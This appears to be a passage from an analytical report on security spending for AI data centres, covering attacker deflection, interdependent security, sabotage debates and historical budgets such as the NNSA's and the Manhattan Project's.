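Suppose a system has ten software flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed.

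| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but the defender benefits later by eventually finding them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is of little use if the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good. The same is probably true of a fence around a campus, so an owner who can afford only half a fence might do better spending the money elsewhere.

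The defender's eventual advantage depends on a limited number of flaws. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender who keeps finding and repairing flaws will eventually fix them all if the number is finite, each flaw always has some chance of discovery, and later updates don't undo the repairs. With 1,000 flaws and at least a 5% chance of finding each one in any round of testing, 231 rounds give the defender at least a 99% chance of fixing them all. If new flaws keep appearing, some may remain open at any given time. Training software changes constantly, so an AI company may never reach the point where more spending on both sides clearly favors defense.

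Missile defense probably never reaches that point. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and stops it 80% of the time. On average, two missiles out of ten get through, or 20 out of 100, so the damage is ten times as great even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. A defender could overcome this only by filling the air around the target completely enough to stop every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They are less sure about drones. Defending drones could hover near a target and stop several attackers in turn, so very large numbers might eventually favor the defender.

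### AI defenses that invite AI attacks

Defensive AI can raise the attacker's return from using AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker whose AI strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect has no value against a defender without AI, so each dollar the defender spends on AI gives the attacker more to undermine.

A simplified version of Bono's formula illustrates this. Suppose half of all attacks succeed when neither side uses AI, and the attacker's AI has no effect except to halve the effectiveness of the defender's AI.

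| Defensive AI | Breach chance, attacker without AI | Breach chance, attacker with AI | Attacker's gain from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Light | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
| Medium | 17% | 25% | 8 points |
| Heavy | 5% | 8% | 4 points |

If using AI costs the attacker as much as a 7.5-point gain is worth, the attacker will use it only against the medium defense. That defender is still much safer than one without any AI, so the result is no reason to avoid AI defenses. But an owner who measures the benefit before attackers adapt will overestimate it. In this example, medium AI defense appears to cut the breach chance by 33 points at first, but cuts it by only 25 once the attacker adapts.

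Bono thinks this kind of provocation is already in the past, because AI tools are now so cheap that attackers use them whatever the defender does. Bono's result for systems with many entry points is more useful today. If a defender splits a fixed capacity to analyze warning signs among ten entry points and doesn't connect what it learns at each, the attacker's advantage is ten times as large as with one entry point. If half of what the defender learns at each point also helps at the others, the advantage is only 1.8 times as large. If all of it helps at the others, the number of entry points makes no difference. Bono doesn't include the cost of connecting the warnings or fit the model to real attacks, but an owner could try connecting them before buying more monitoring for each system separately.

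### The dispute over sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from hacking to air strikes, and that hardening is impractical. In their view, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground would be hard to cool and expand and would still be exposed to hackers and insiders.

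Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an owner can rebuild a data center, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. A determined state might also put its data centers underground after all. They conclude that an attack on an AI project is much less certain to succeed than a nuclear strike.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably delay an AI project instead of stopping it. Developers can restore a model saved before the damage, and an attack on hardware is unlikely to reach all of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, which it acknowledges are a small sample, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them.

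A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the original claim by arguing that the largest AI projects need enormous concentrations of computing, which states can find and disrupt. This argument was strong in 2025 but is somewhat weaker now that Google DeepMind has trained a model across four regions, although that model was small by current standards.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The strikes of 2026 support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a state can easily disrupt a building, while Yandex's account of moving its supercomputers to safety fits the critics' view that stopping a project is harder. A rival that wants to slow down an AI company would care about the cost of each month of delay. Even a cheap attack on a building can have a high cost per month if the project restarts elsewhere three weeks later, but that cost can be low if the company has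 only one campus large enough for the work.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Even with ρ fixed at 0.1, the recommended budget ranges from 2.5% to 50% of the value at stake, depending on the attacker's fixed cost, how effective the attacker's spending is, how many parts must hold, and who moves first. Five measurements would narrow this range.

- **The number of indispensable parts.** Going from one part to five raises the price of deterrence from 10% to 50% of v_D. An owner can count the parts without any outside data.
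- **The length of real outages.** Repair drills and the records of AWS and Yandex would improve estimates of v_D, especially if the companies published separate times for chips, power and cooling.
- **The price of protection that works.** Contracts for the UAE campus would show what burial and air defense cost. Realistic tests at sites with different budgets would show how much safety each extra dollar buys.
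- **Failed attacks.** Estimating m requires the success rate at sites with different levels of protection, which armed forces may know but rarely publish.
- **What attackers spend.** In the lottery contest, an attacker that chooses its best reply has a stake of v_A = (d + a)²/d. If an owner spent $50 million on protection and the attacker spent $10 million, disruption was worth about $72 million to the attacker. This would be an overestimate if real attackers overspend as much as the students did, and an underestimate if the attack also had a large fixed cost that the $10 million leaves out.

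## Allow for attackers who move on to another owner's site

A company that hardens its campus may divert the attacker to a competitor's. Unlike a single owner of both sites, the company has little reason to consider the added risk to the competitor, so the two companies may each keep spending just to be the less attractive target.

Economists began modeling attackers who switch targets in the 1980s, in work on terrorism. In their model, a terrorist group decides whether to attack and which of two targets to strike, and each target's precautions change the group's estimate of its chances of success. Enders and Sandler, in *Terrorism*, ask whether two governments facing the same group would spend too much or too little on deterring it. If an attack harms only the country where it happens, each government gains by pushing it across the border, and both tend to spend too much. If an attack also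 harms the other country's citizens or businesses, each government gains less by pushing it away, and both may spend too little.

### Two owners and one attack

Suppose an attacker will certainly hit one of two sites, and the hit will cost that site's owner 100. Each site's risk equals the other site's share of total protection. An owner who spends x while the neighbor spends y then expects a total cost of

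100 · y/(x + y) + x

1. The owner's last dollar lowers its expected loss by 100 · y/(x + y)², so it stops spending when this equals 1.
2. The neighbor reasons the same way, so x = y.
3. The condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1, and each owner spends 25.

Together the owners spend 50, but one of them still loses 100. This is the lottery contest with equal stakes, except that the owners are competing with each other. If the attacker always hits the less protected site, the owners are in an auction contest instead and spend a total of 100 on average.

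The problem gets worse with more owners. If each site's risk is inversely proportional to its protection, n owners together spend 100(n − 1)/n, which rises from 50 for two owners to 90 for ten.

How much each owner spends also depends on how an attack on one affects the other. If an attack also costs the neighbor 40, perhaps because they share customers, moving it saves an owner only 60, and each spends 15. If the neighbor instead picks up business worth 20, each spends 30.

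### When protection prevents the attack

An attacker who finds both sites well protected may give up, so each owner's spending can also benefit its neighbor. Owners ignore that benefit, which gives them a reason to spend too little, but they still have a reason to spend too much because protecting one site can send the attacker to the other.

Let T be total protection and A the chance of an attack. If the two owners spend equally, one more dollar from either moves risk worth 100 · A/(2T) to the neighbor. If that dollar also lowers A by b, it saves the owners 100b in total, split equally between them. The neighbor's added risk and share of the saving cancel when A/T = b, which means that 1% more protection lowers A by 1%. Owners who decide separately spend more than the best joint budget if, at that budget, 1% more protection lowers A by less than 1%, and they spend less if it lowers A by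 more.

The next table assumes that the chance of an attack halves each time total protection rises by a fixed amount. The last column shows the extra cost, including both losses and spending, when owners decide separately.

| Protection that halves the chance of an attack | Separate owners spend | Best joint spending | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No amount does | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 48 | 0 | 20 |
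| 50 | 44 | 24 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 28 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 17 | 19 | 0.4 |

Deflection wastes a lot of money only when protection does little to stop the attacker from striking somewhere. In the last two rows, separate owners spend too little, but the two biases nearly cancel and their mistake costs little.

### When one owner's weakness endangers the others

The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that another airline had checked in and transferred. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses this kind of risk to show how owners can spend too little on security.

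In their example, two airlines decide whether to pay 95 for a system that screens the bags they check in themselves. Without it, an airline has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, at a cost of 1,000. An airline without the system also has a 20% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, which doesn't screen transferred bags. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

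| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| This airline doesn't | 100 | 280 |

Screening is worthwhile for each airline only if the other screens too. It is therefore stable for both to screen, at a cost of 95 each, or for neither to screen, at a cost of 280 each. The airlines can get stuck in the more expensive outcome whenever the system costs between 80 and 100.

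How much an owner would pay for protection depends heavily on how many others one failure can reach. With ten airlines, each bomb can still destroy only one plane, and an airline would pay up to about 82 for screening even if no other airline had it. In a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others, and with ten owners and the same probabilities, Kunreuther and Heal's formula puts the limit at 13. An AI company that shares a remote maintenance system with nine others is closer to the network than to the airlines.

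*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a version of this problem in which firms' AI agents depend on a common model and can pass a compromise to one another. If there are two firms and each one's risk includes half of the other's, each buys only two thirds of the prevention that would be best for both. A credible assurance is enough for Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, but here a promise by one firm gives the other no reason to buy more, because each firm's preferred amount stays the same whatever the other does.

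Owners may also share a single defense, such as an air defense battery that covers two campuses. According to Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, when protection depends only on the owners' total effort, the owner with the most to gain per dollar pays for everything and the other pays nothing. Suppose one company has 100 at stake and the other 60, and total spending x stops an attack with probability 1 − e^(−x/20). The first company spends 32 and the second spends nothing, although a total of 42 would be best for the two combined.

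If the weaker company's effort determines both companies' safety, each spends 22, although 28 each would be best. The company with less at stake won't spend more than 22, and the other gains nothing by spending more alone.

### Networks can have too much protection and too little

*How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) studies owners who each control one node and benefit from belonging to a large connected group. In the model, protection is perfect and the attacker sees it before striking.

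Suppose ten nodes form a star, with one hub linked to the other nine. A connected group is worth the square of its size, so the network is worth 100 and each owner gets 10. Protecting the hub costs 15, and hitting a node costs the attacker 50. The hub's owner won't pay 15 to save its own share of 10, so the attacker destroys the hub and leaves nine isolated nodes worth 9 in all, even though spending 15 on protection would have saved the whole network.

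If a network has two hubs, each owner may be willing to protect its hub only if the other does too, as with the airlines. But owners can also protect too much. Dziubiński and Goyal give an example in which protecting one well-placed node would keep the network together, yet five other owners each protect their own nodes instead. None of the five can safely stop, because the other four nodes can't hold the network together by themselves, and the owner of the well-placed node has no reason to start protecting it.

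*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models infection that spreads between linked owners, which gives them a reason to spend too little on security. They do spend too little when attacks are random and all owners have the same position in the network. When the attacker sees each owner's security and picks its target, an owner also spends to avoid being picked, which can lead to too much spending. In one example with two linked owners, each buys a 66% chance of resisting infection, although 63% would be best for both.

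The overinvestment in that example is small, and it depends on how well the attacker can aim. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an attack takes more effort the more it concentrates on one target. Owners underinvest if this extra effort is large, because the attack is then nearly random, and overinvest if it is small enough. Satellite images make a large campus easy to target. Finding out which of a hundred firms has the weakest login controls takes more work, although AI may be making this easier.

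### Evidence from airports and embassies

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that incidents involving diplomats also fell after the detectors were installed, but assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-takings rose. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found a one-for-one shift from hijackings to other complex operations such as kidnappings, and no change in the total number of incidents.

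Embassies are a similar but less certain example. Sandler said in an article from the NSF, the US science funding agency, that fortifying American missions had reduced attacks on them but led to more assassinations of officials and military personnel outside. However, a systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found that fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats don't appear to reduce attacks on them. The review also found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and may have shifted attacks elsewhere, but it found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure.

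The one-for-one estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as a budget figure. It also counts incidents without weighing their severity, and a kidnapping may do much less harm than the hijacking it replaced.

A defense may be worthwhile even if the attacker responds by changing methods. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker divides its effort between a route the defender can watch and one it can't. Suppose the two routes are equally damaging at first, and monitoring then cuts the attacker's return on the watched route by 63%. With one plausible rate of diminishing returns, the attacker raises the share of its effort on the unwatched route from 50% to 88%. Damage through that route rises by a third, but total damage falls by a quarter. Monitoring may still do more harm than good if the damage through the unwatched route is irreversible.

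### Hidden car trackers

Lojack is a small radio transmitter that is hidden in a car and helps police find the car after a theft. It doesn't make a thief less likely to take that particular car, because the thief can't tell which cars have one. If thefts fall, other drivers get most of the benefit.

NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reported in the 1990s that since Lojack arrived, car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark, and almost 20% in the Los Angeles and Long Beach area. These are total declines, so other causes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities*, estimated the device's own effect and concluded that one more Lojack in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. The buyer got less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few people bought one.

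Lojack's introduction in Mexico supports the same explanation. Whether other drivers benefited there depended on whether thieves knew which cars had the device, because a thief who knows can take one without it.

Kunreuther and Heal make the same distinction for burglar alarms. A sign on the front lawn advertising the alarm sends burglars next door. If the owner tells only the police, the alarm doesn't make a break-in at that house less likely, but burglars who know that some houses have alarms may avoid the whole neighborhood. A data center's fences and interceptors are like the sign, and its unannounced network monitoring is like the hidden tracker.

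### A test for AI firms and host countries

To find out which problem it has, an owner can take a proposed measure and estimate two effects on its neighbors for every ten successful attacks the measure would prevent at its own site:

- how many extra attacks would succeed at other owners' sites;
- how many attacks would no longer spread to other owners or reach them through a shared system.

If the first number is larger, the neighbors are worse off and owners will tend to spend too much on this kind of measure. If the second is larger, owners will tend to spend too little.

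Suppose a new wall around a campus would prevent ten successful attacks. If six of the attackers went to a competitor and half of them succeeded there, the wall would cause three successful attacks. If only one of the original ten would have spread, the competitor is worse off by two. Now suppose that tighter controls on a cooling contractor's remote access would also prevent ten attacks, of which eight would have reached the contractor's other customers. If one attacker found another way into a competitor, the other customers are better off by seven. (The comparison assumes that each attack does about the same damage.)

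| What the owner pays for | Main effect on other owners | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walls or interceptors around one campus | The attacker may choose a similar campus | Too much |
| Air defense covering several campuses | All of them are safer | Too little |
| Security at a shared chip supplier | All its customers are safer | Too little |
| Protection of a shared substation or power line | All its users are safer | Too little |
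| Hidden monitoring | Attackers can't tell who has it | Too little |

The attacker's aim can change these tendencies. A state that wants to stop the leading AI project may see no point in attacking a minor one. If the leader's campus is worth 100 to the attacker and an undefended competitor's is worth 30, the attacker switches only once attacks on the leader succeed less than 30% of the time. A state that wants to retaliate has many more alternatives. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 233 data centers in the Gulf had suffered any effect from the conflict by mid-March 2026, which leaves more than 200 other sites. The attacker could also hit a target outside the industry, such as a refinery, and a host government should count that damage even if AI companies don't.

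The same test applies to host countries. Interceptors like those the UAE is adding could make a neighboring country's sites look easier to hit, while a radar network that warns both countries would protect both. Outsiders can't tell from Iran's return to targets in Bahrain in July whether deflection is already happening, because they don't know which other targets Iran considered.

Countries and companies outside the war may gain from its attacks. Semafor quotes a fund manager who saw "even more action than we expected" in European data centers during the war. An owner who expects to gain a neighbor's customers has more reason to deflect an attack and less reason to help prevent one.

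### Standards and warnings

Minimum standards work best when one owner's weak security puts other owners at risk. In the airline example, a penalty of slightly more than 15 for failing to screen would make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline did, so both would screen and neither would pay the penalty.

Owners can enforce standards without a government. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen. AI companies could likewise refuse a contractor remote access unless it met a security standard at all its customers' sites. The companies wouldn't all have to agree at the start. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) generalize the model in *Interdependent Security*. They work out when a group of owners can tip the rest into investing, and find that the smallest such group is also the cheapest.

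Nagaraj and Lee would set a firm's required minimum by how many others it could endanger, so a small contractor with access to ten campuses might face stricter rules than a large company with access to only one. Separating the firms' systems would also help, but only if each requires different credentials, so that one stolen password doesn't open them all.

A standard for visible protection can make deflection more expensive. In the two-site example where the attack is certain, a required minimum of 30 per site would raise total spending from 50 to 60 without preventing anything.

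Shared warnings have a similar limit. Enders and Sandler's model of two governments shows that sharing intelligence without coordinating deterrence can be worse than not cooperating. If two owners learn that an attacker is about to strike one of them, each may rush to look less vulnerable than the other. A warning about a flaw in software they both use avoids this problem, because one owner's repair doesn't weaken the other's system. AI firms could therefore start by sharing information about technical flaws, and share warnings about likely targets only once they have agreed how to respond.

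### Insurance and joint defense

An ordinary insurer pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them, so it has no reason to reward a customer for protecting others. In the airline example, if neither airline screens yet, one that starts screening saves itself 80 and the other airline 180. Its own insurer would offer a discount of at most 80 for a system that costs 95. A single insurer covering both airlines could offer up to 260. Ayres and Levitt found that the discounts insurers actually gave for Lojack were well below the best level for society.

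Courts could make owners pay for the harm their weak defenses cause, but Varian shows that if both owners must be careful, full compensation can remove the victim's reason to take care. He recommends a standard of due care, under which an owner pays only if it fell short of that standard. Proving where an attack started may be hard, and a company may limit its liability by contract, as Yandex did for drone strikes.

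Owners can also insure one another. If two owners face an attack that is sure to come and agree to split the loss, each loses 50 wherever the attacker strikes. Neither gains by deflecting the attack, so they avoid the wasted spending of 50. But the same agreement can do harm when protection prevents attacks. In the earlier table's example where every 10 of protection halves the chance of an attack, splitting the loss would cut total spending from 25 to 18, further below the best total of 28. The owners would no longer spend to deflect attacks onto each other, but they would still free-ride on each other's protection.

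Joint defense can avoid both mistakes because the members choose one budget for all their sites. It is the best remedy for deflection among the members, though it may push attacks toward owners who are left out. The agreement is also hard to maintain. When an attack is certain and neither owner has any protection, either can break the agreement by building a small fence, which sends the attacker to the other's site. A binding contract is therefore better than a promise, and the members may need to compensate any owner who gets less protection than it would have bought alone.

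Varian shows that the order in which members commit money also matters. In the earlier example of two companies with stakes of 100 and 60, the one with more at stake pays 32 if both decide at once. If it can commit first, it does better to pay nothing and leave the other company to pay 22, which lowers the chance of stopping an attack from 80% to 67%. A government organizing a shared air defense system should therefore get a binding commitment first from the company with less at stake.

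## Compare the budget with past high-security programs

Before an owner commits money, alone or with its neighbors, it can compare its planned budget with what earlier high-security programs spent. Planners like this check because it doesn't require estimates of ρ or m, which nobody knows well. It can reveal a budget that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it can't determine whether 5% is better than 7%.

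### The share depends on what counts

A program's security share is its security spending divided by its total spending. Planners have to decide what counts as each, and whether to measure them over one year or the program's whole life. The US nuclear weapons complex shows how much these choices matter. It is also the best-documented case, because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has to justify its budget to Congress line by line.

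In the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the NNSA requests $27.4 billion for weapons work. The next table adds one kind of security at a time.

| What counts as security | Running total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards | $0.69 billion | 2.5% |
| The rest of the physical security program, such as sensors, clearances and control of nuclear material | $1.31 billion | 4.8% |
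| Cybersecurity | $1.76 billion | 6.4% |
| Armed transport of weapons and material | $2.34 billion | 8.5% |
| Checks against tampering with weapons or the means of making them | $2.46 billion | 9.0% |

An AI company should compare itself with the bottom row, because it also has to worry about hackers and about someone secretly altering its product.

The share also depends on the denominator. The NNSA also runs nonproliferation and naval reactor programs, and its whole request is $32.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The physical security program's share falls from 4.8% to 4.0% when measured against that total.

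A single year's share can also be misleading. Spending on physical security rises by 5% from 2026 to 2027, but its share falls from 6.1% to 4.8% because the weapons budget grows by 35%. Under the widest definition, the 2026 share was 10.6%, or 8.9% if the total includes $3.9 billion of one-off funding.

The share of a program's spending that goes to security can be different over its whole life than in any one year. Suppose a campus costs $10 billion to build, with 5% of that spent on security, and $1 billion a year to run, with 8% spent on security. Over construction and ten years of operation, security's share is 6.5%, which isn't directly comparable to its share of another program's construction budget.

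Security's share of spending also varies widely between sites. In 2026 security took 2.6% of the NNSA's weapons spending at Kansas City, which makes non-nuclear parts, and 3.6% at Los Alamos. It took 9.3% at the Y-12 plant, which handles enriched uranium, 15.4% at Pantex, which assembles and dismantles warheads, and 20.6% at the Nevada test site. An owner who applied the average share to every site would repeat the mistake of dividing a budget into equal shares.

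Even these figures can be misleading. Nevada's share drops to 12.2% in 2027 although its security spending rises by 4%. At the Savannah River Site, security spending rose from $10 million in 2025 to $131 million in 2026. The increase probably reflects a change in which office pays the guards, since a site is unlikely to need thirteen times as much protection within a year.

### The Manhattan Project

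The program that built the first atomic bombs seems an ideal comparison because it was large, urgent and a valuable target for sabotage, and it left detailed records. General Leslie Groves, who led it, commissioned a 36-volume history, the *Manhattan District History*. The Department of Energy has put it online, though some passages are still secret.

The volume on security counts more than 1,000 investigations of possible subversion and over 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Those numbers show how busy the investigators were, but not what their work cost.

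The usual cost totals for the Manhattan Project don't help either, because they don't separate guards and investigators from other spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, excluding the Army Air Forces' costs for modifying bombers and training their crews. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein breaks down the total, $2 billion in dollars of the time, by site.

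The Manhattan Project's own accounts might still understate what its security cost, because the Army may have paid some of the people involved from other budgets. *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016) describes a security section that handled personnel, information, facilities and training, and later gained agents from the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps. A history on the Federation of American Scientists website adds that the Army's intelligence staff assigned one of its own officers to the project.

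A broader study, Brookings' *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, has a chapter on the costs of nuclear secrecy. The book estimates that American nuclear weapons cost $5.48 trillion from 1940 to 1996. That total includes protecting secrets, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in Issues in Science and Technology, but it also includes deploying the weapons, defending against nuclear attack and managing waste, so a share of it would be a poor guide to the cost of protecting a factory.

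A figure for the share of the Manhattan Project's budget spent on security would also need a caveat. Soviet agents penetrated the project, although its official history, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, claimed that the security staff had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." This failure to stop theft doesn't show that the plants were badly defended against sabotage, but an owner shouldn't assume that a famous program spent the right amount.

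### Secret military programs and classified information

A special access program is a military project with stricter secrecy than an ordinary classified one. To find the cost of the extra secrecy, an analyst would need to compare similar projects with and without it, but the projects were hard to find. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *Special Access Programs* (1988) that the Defense Department had no clear definition of such programs, no complete list of them and no way to tell how many existed. A later review with the same title found that the Air Force and Navy did not routinely file required annual reports.

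GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) compared the costs, delays and performance of special access programs with those of other programs, but the public version is a summary of a classified report. Even a complete comparison might not isolate the cost of secrecy, because the military may use its most difficult technology in its most secret programs.

According to *Pentagon Budget Goes Black* (2005), 19% of the Pentagon's acquisition budget, about $28 billion, went to classified programs. This figure is not a measure of security spending, because it includes the cost of the aircraft and other equipment, and only an unknown part of it paid for keeping them secret.

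The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* estimates that US agencies spent $18.39 billion protecting and managing classified information that year, and that contractors spent another $1.49 billion. The agencies spent $6.59 billion of their total on computer systems and only $2.63 billion on physical security.

The natural comparison is with total spending on classified work, but the estimate doesn't include that total. The estimate equals 0.5% of all federal spending (about $4 trillion) and 3% of defense spending (about $600 billion). Neither percentage is a sensible target for a data center, because most federal money pays for work that needs no secrecy.

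The estimates are also hard to compare over time. The 2010 total of $10.17 billion left out the CIA and several other intelligence agencies, according to the National Coalition for History. The 2016 total of $16.89 billion included $2.38 billion from the intelligence community, ClearanceJobs reports. Costs seem to have grown by 66%, but the increase is about 43% if the intelligence community's costs are excluded from the 2016 total.

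Agencies fill in a form that defines each category. CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* (2017), for example, includes background investigations and polygraph tests under personnel security. But agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had trouble dividing costs where requirements overlap, and the office can't audit or reconstruct their figures.

### Nuclear plants and corporate cybersecurity

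Commercial nuclear plants are in some ways a closer match for an AI company. Their private owners pay for guards who have to be ready for an armed assault, while the government remains responsible for stopping an enemy air force. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have estimated that physical security takes up roughly 10% of American plants' operating and maintenance budgets. If those budgets make up three fifths of the cost of producing electricity, with fuel and equipment making up the rest, security accounts for about 6% of the total as a rough industry average.

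Corporate cybersecurity spending is measured against a much narrower base, the IT budget. In a 2025 survey by IANS Research and Artico Search, security made up about 11% of companies' IT budgets. For a retailer that spends 5% of its money on IT, that is about half a percent of total spending. Computing is most of an AI company's budget, so the same 11% would be a much larger share of its total spending. At Larkfield it would come to $374 million a year. But a campus with twice as many identical chips doesn't need twice as many people to secure its software.

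The NNSA's cybersecurity share also depends on what the total includes. Cybersecurity is 48% of its combined budget for IT and cybersecurity, but 24% if the total also includes its separate program for weapons simulation and supercomputing.

| Case | Share | What the share measures | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | No reliable figure | | Usual totals don't separate security; the Army may have paid some staff |
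| US nuclear weapons complex, 2027 request | 4.8% to 9.0% | Security as a share of weapons spending | Security features inside new buildings |
| Secret military programs | No reliable figure | | No clean comparison with ordinary programs |
| US classified information, 2017 | $18.39 billion, but no usable share | | No total for classified work; figures can't be audited |
| Commercial nuclear plants | About 10% | Physical security as a share of operations and maintenance | Industry average; excludes fuel and major equipment |
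| Corporate cybersecurity, 2025 | About 11% | Cybersecurity as a share of IT budgets | Leaves out most company spending and most physical security |

### The 37% rule

Economists have also proposed a spending ceiling that doesn't depend on past programs. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) studied two families of formulas for how security spending lowers the chance of a breach. In both, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing.

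The limit holds whenever each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let E be the expected loss without protection, z the best budget, and s the fraction of the risk that remains after spending z.

1. The last dollar must save exactly one dollar. The remaining expected loss is sE, so that dollar removes a fraction 1/(sE) of it.
2. Each earlier dollar removed at least the same fraction. The total reduction, measured as ln(1/s), is therefore at least z/(sE), which means that z is at most E · s · ln(1/s).
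3. The largest possible value of s · ln(1/s) is 1/e, so z is at most E/e.

The one-target lottery contest satisfies this condition if the attacker's spending is fixed, and its ceiling of 25% is below 37%.

The rule fails for some other breach functions. Jan Willemson published counterexamples in 2006 in which the best budget reaches half of the expected loss, or nearly all of it under slightly weaker assumptions. For example, suppose every dollar of protection lowers the expected loss by $1.10 until no risk is left. Against an expected loss of $100 million, the owner should spend about $91 million. The rule also fails if protection works only when complete. If a $90 million barrier would remove the whole $100 million loss but half a barrier would do nothing, the owner should spend the $90 million.

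Deterrence can also justify spending more than the rule allows, since an owner who moves first may do best to spend as much as half of a site's value. Gordon and Loeb assume the threat stays the same however much the owner spends, which fits routine cybercrime better than a rival state watching a campus.

The rule gives Larkfield a much lower spending limit than the historical shares suggest. In the earlier example, a 5% yearly chance of a 200-day shutdown gave an expected loss of $93 million, so the owner should spend at most $34 million a year, or 1% of the campus's yearly computing cost. Spending the NNSA's 4.8% would cost $163 million a year, which is within the limit only if the yearly chance of such a shutdown is at least 24%.

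Both figures can be reasonable because the stakes differ. The theft of a nuclear weapon could cause damage far greater than the NNSA's yearly budget, while Larkfield's $93 million includes only lost computing. An AI company whose model could cause comparable harm if stolen would have more reason to spend like the NNSA, but mainly on preventing theft.

### What the shares leave out

Some security spending appears in budgets as construction. The NNSA's new uranium plant at Y-12 will cost $10.35 billion and replace a building that doesn't meet modern safety and security standards. If 5% of that paid for security features, those features would cost about $520 million, or 40% of the physical security program's budget for 2027. The NNSA also plans to spend nearly $200 million on two buildings for guards at Los Alamos, and lists both under infrastructure.

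Secrecy also causes delays, which rarely appear as security costs. In 2017 a backlog of clearance investigations was making it hard for contractors to meet their obligations, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. When an engineer waits six months for access, the company usually records the salary as an engineering expense.

Secrecy can even weaken protection. GAO found that the Defense Department had left many of its most sensitive assets out of its plans for protecting critical infrastructure because they were too secret to identify (Federation of American Scientists, *Some Classified DoD Assets Are Too Secret to Protect*). A budget that combines spending on secrecy and guards would count both as security, even where the secrecy makes protection less effective.

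Historical comparisons also suffer from survivorship bias, because people tend to study the programs that worked. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* describes the record of classified programs as mixed and names the Corona reconnaissance satellites as a success. The F-117 and B-2 aircraft are other well-known successes. A secret program that failed after a leak or sabotage may have left no public budget, so the average share of spending that famous programs devoted to security could be too low for safety. It could also be too high, if those programs had more money than they needed.

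### Three explanations for a low share

Suppose three owners each spend 3% of what a site is worth to them. In the first case, the attacker has little to gain. In the second, the attacker has ten times as much to gain, but each dollar of defense is as effective as ten dollars of attack. In the third, the attacker has as much at stake as the owner, their dollars are equally effective, and the owner has spent too little. The table uses the lottery contest and assumes that the attacker anticipates the owner's spending.

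| Reason for spending 3% | Value ratio ρ | Best budget | Site survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak threat | 0.032 | 3% | 97% |
| Cheap protection | 0.32 | 3% | 97% |
| Underspending | 1 | 25% | 17% |

Until someone attacks, all three owners have the same budget and the same clean record. The NNSA's transport program reports that it has lost no cargo since 1974. That could mean that its armed convoys are very good, that they deter attackers, or that few people have ever seriously considered attacking one.

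Tests can help tell these explanations apart. The NNSA tests how well its guards and security systems perform, and an AI company could hire people to attempt a break-in. If a low-budget team repeatedly got in, that would suggest the company was spending too little. Repeated failure would be more reassuring, although it wouldn't show how well the site would withstand an attack by a state.

### The range the records support

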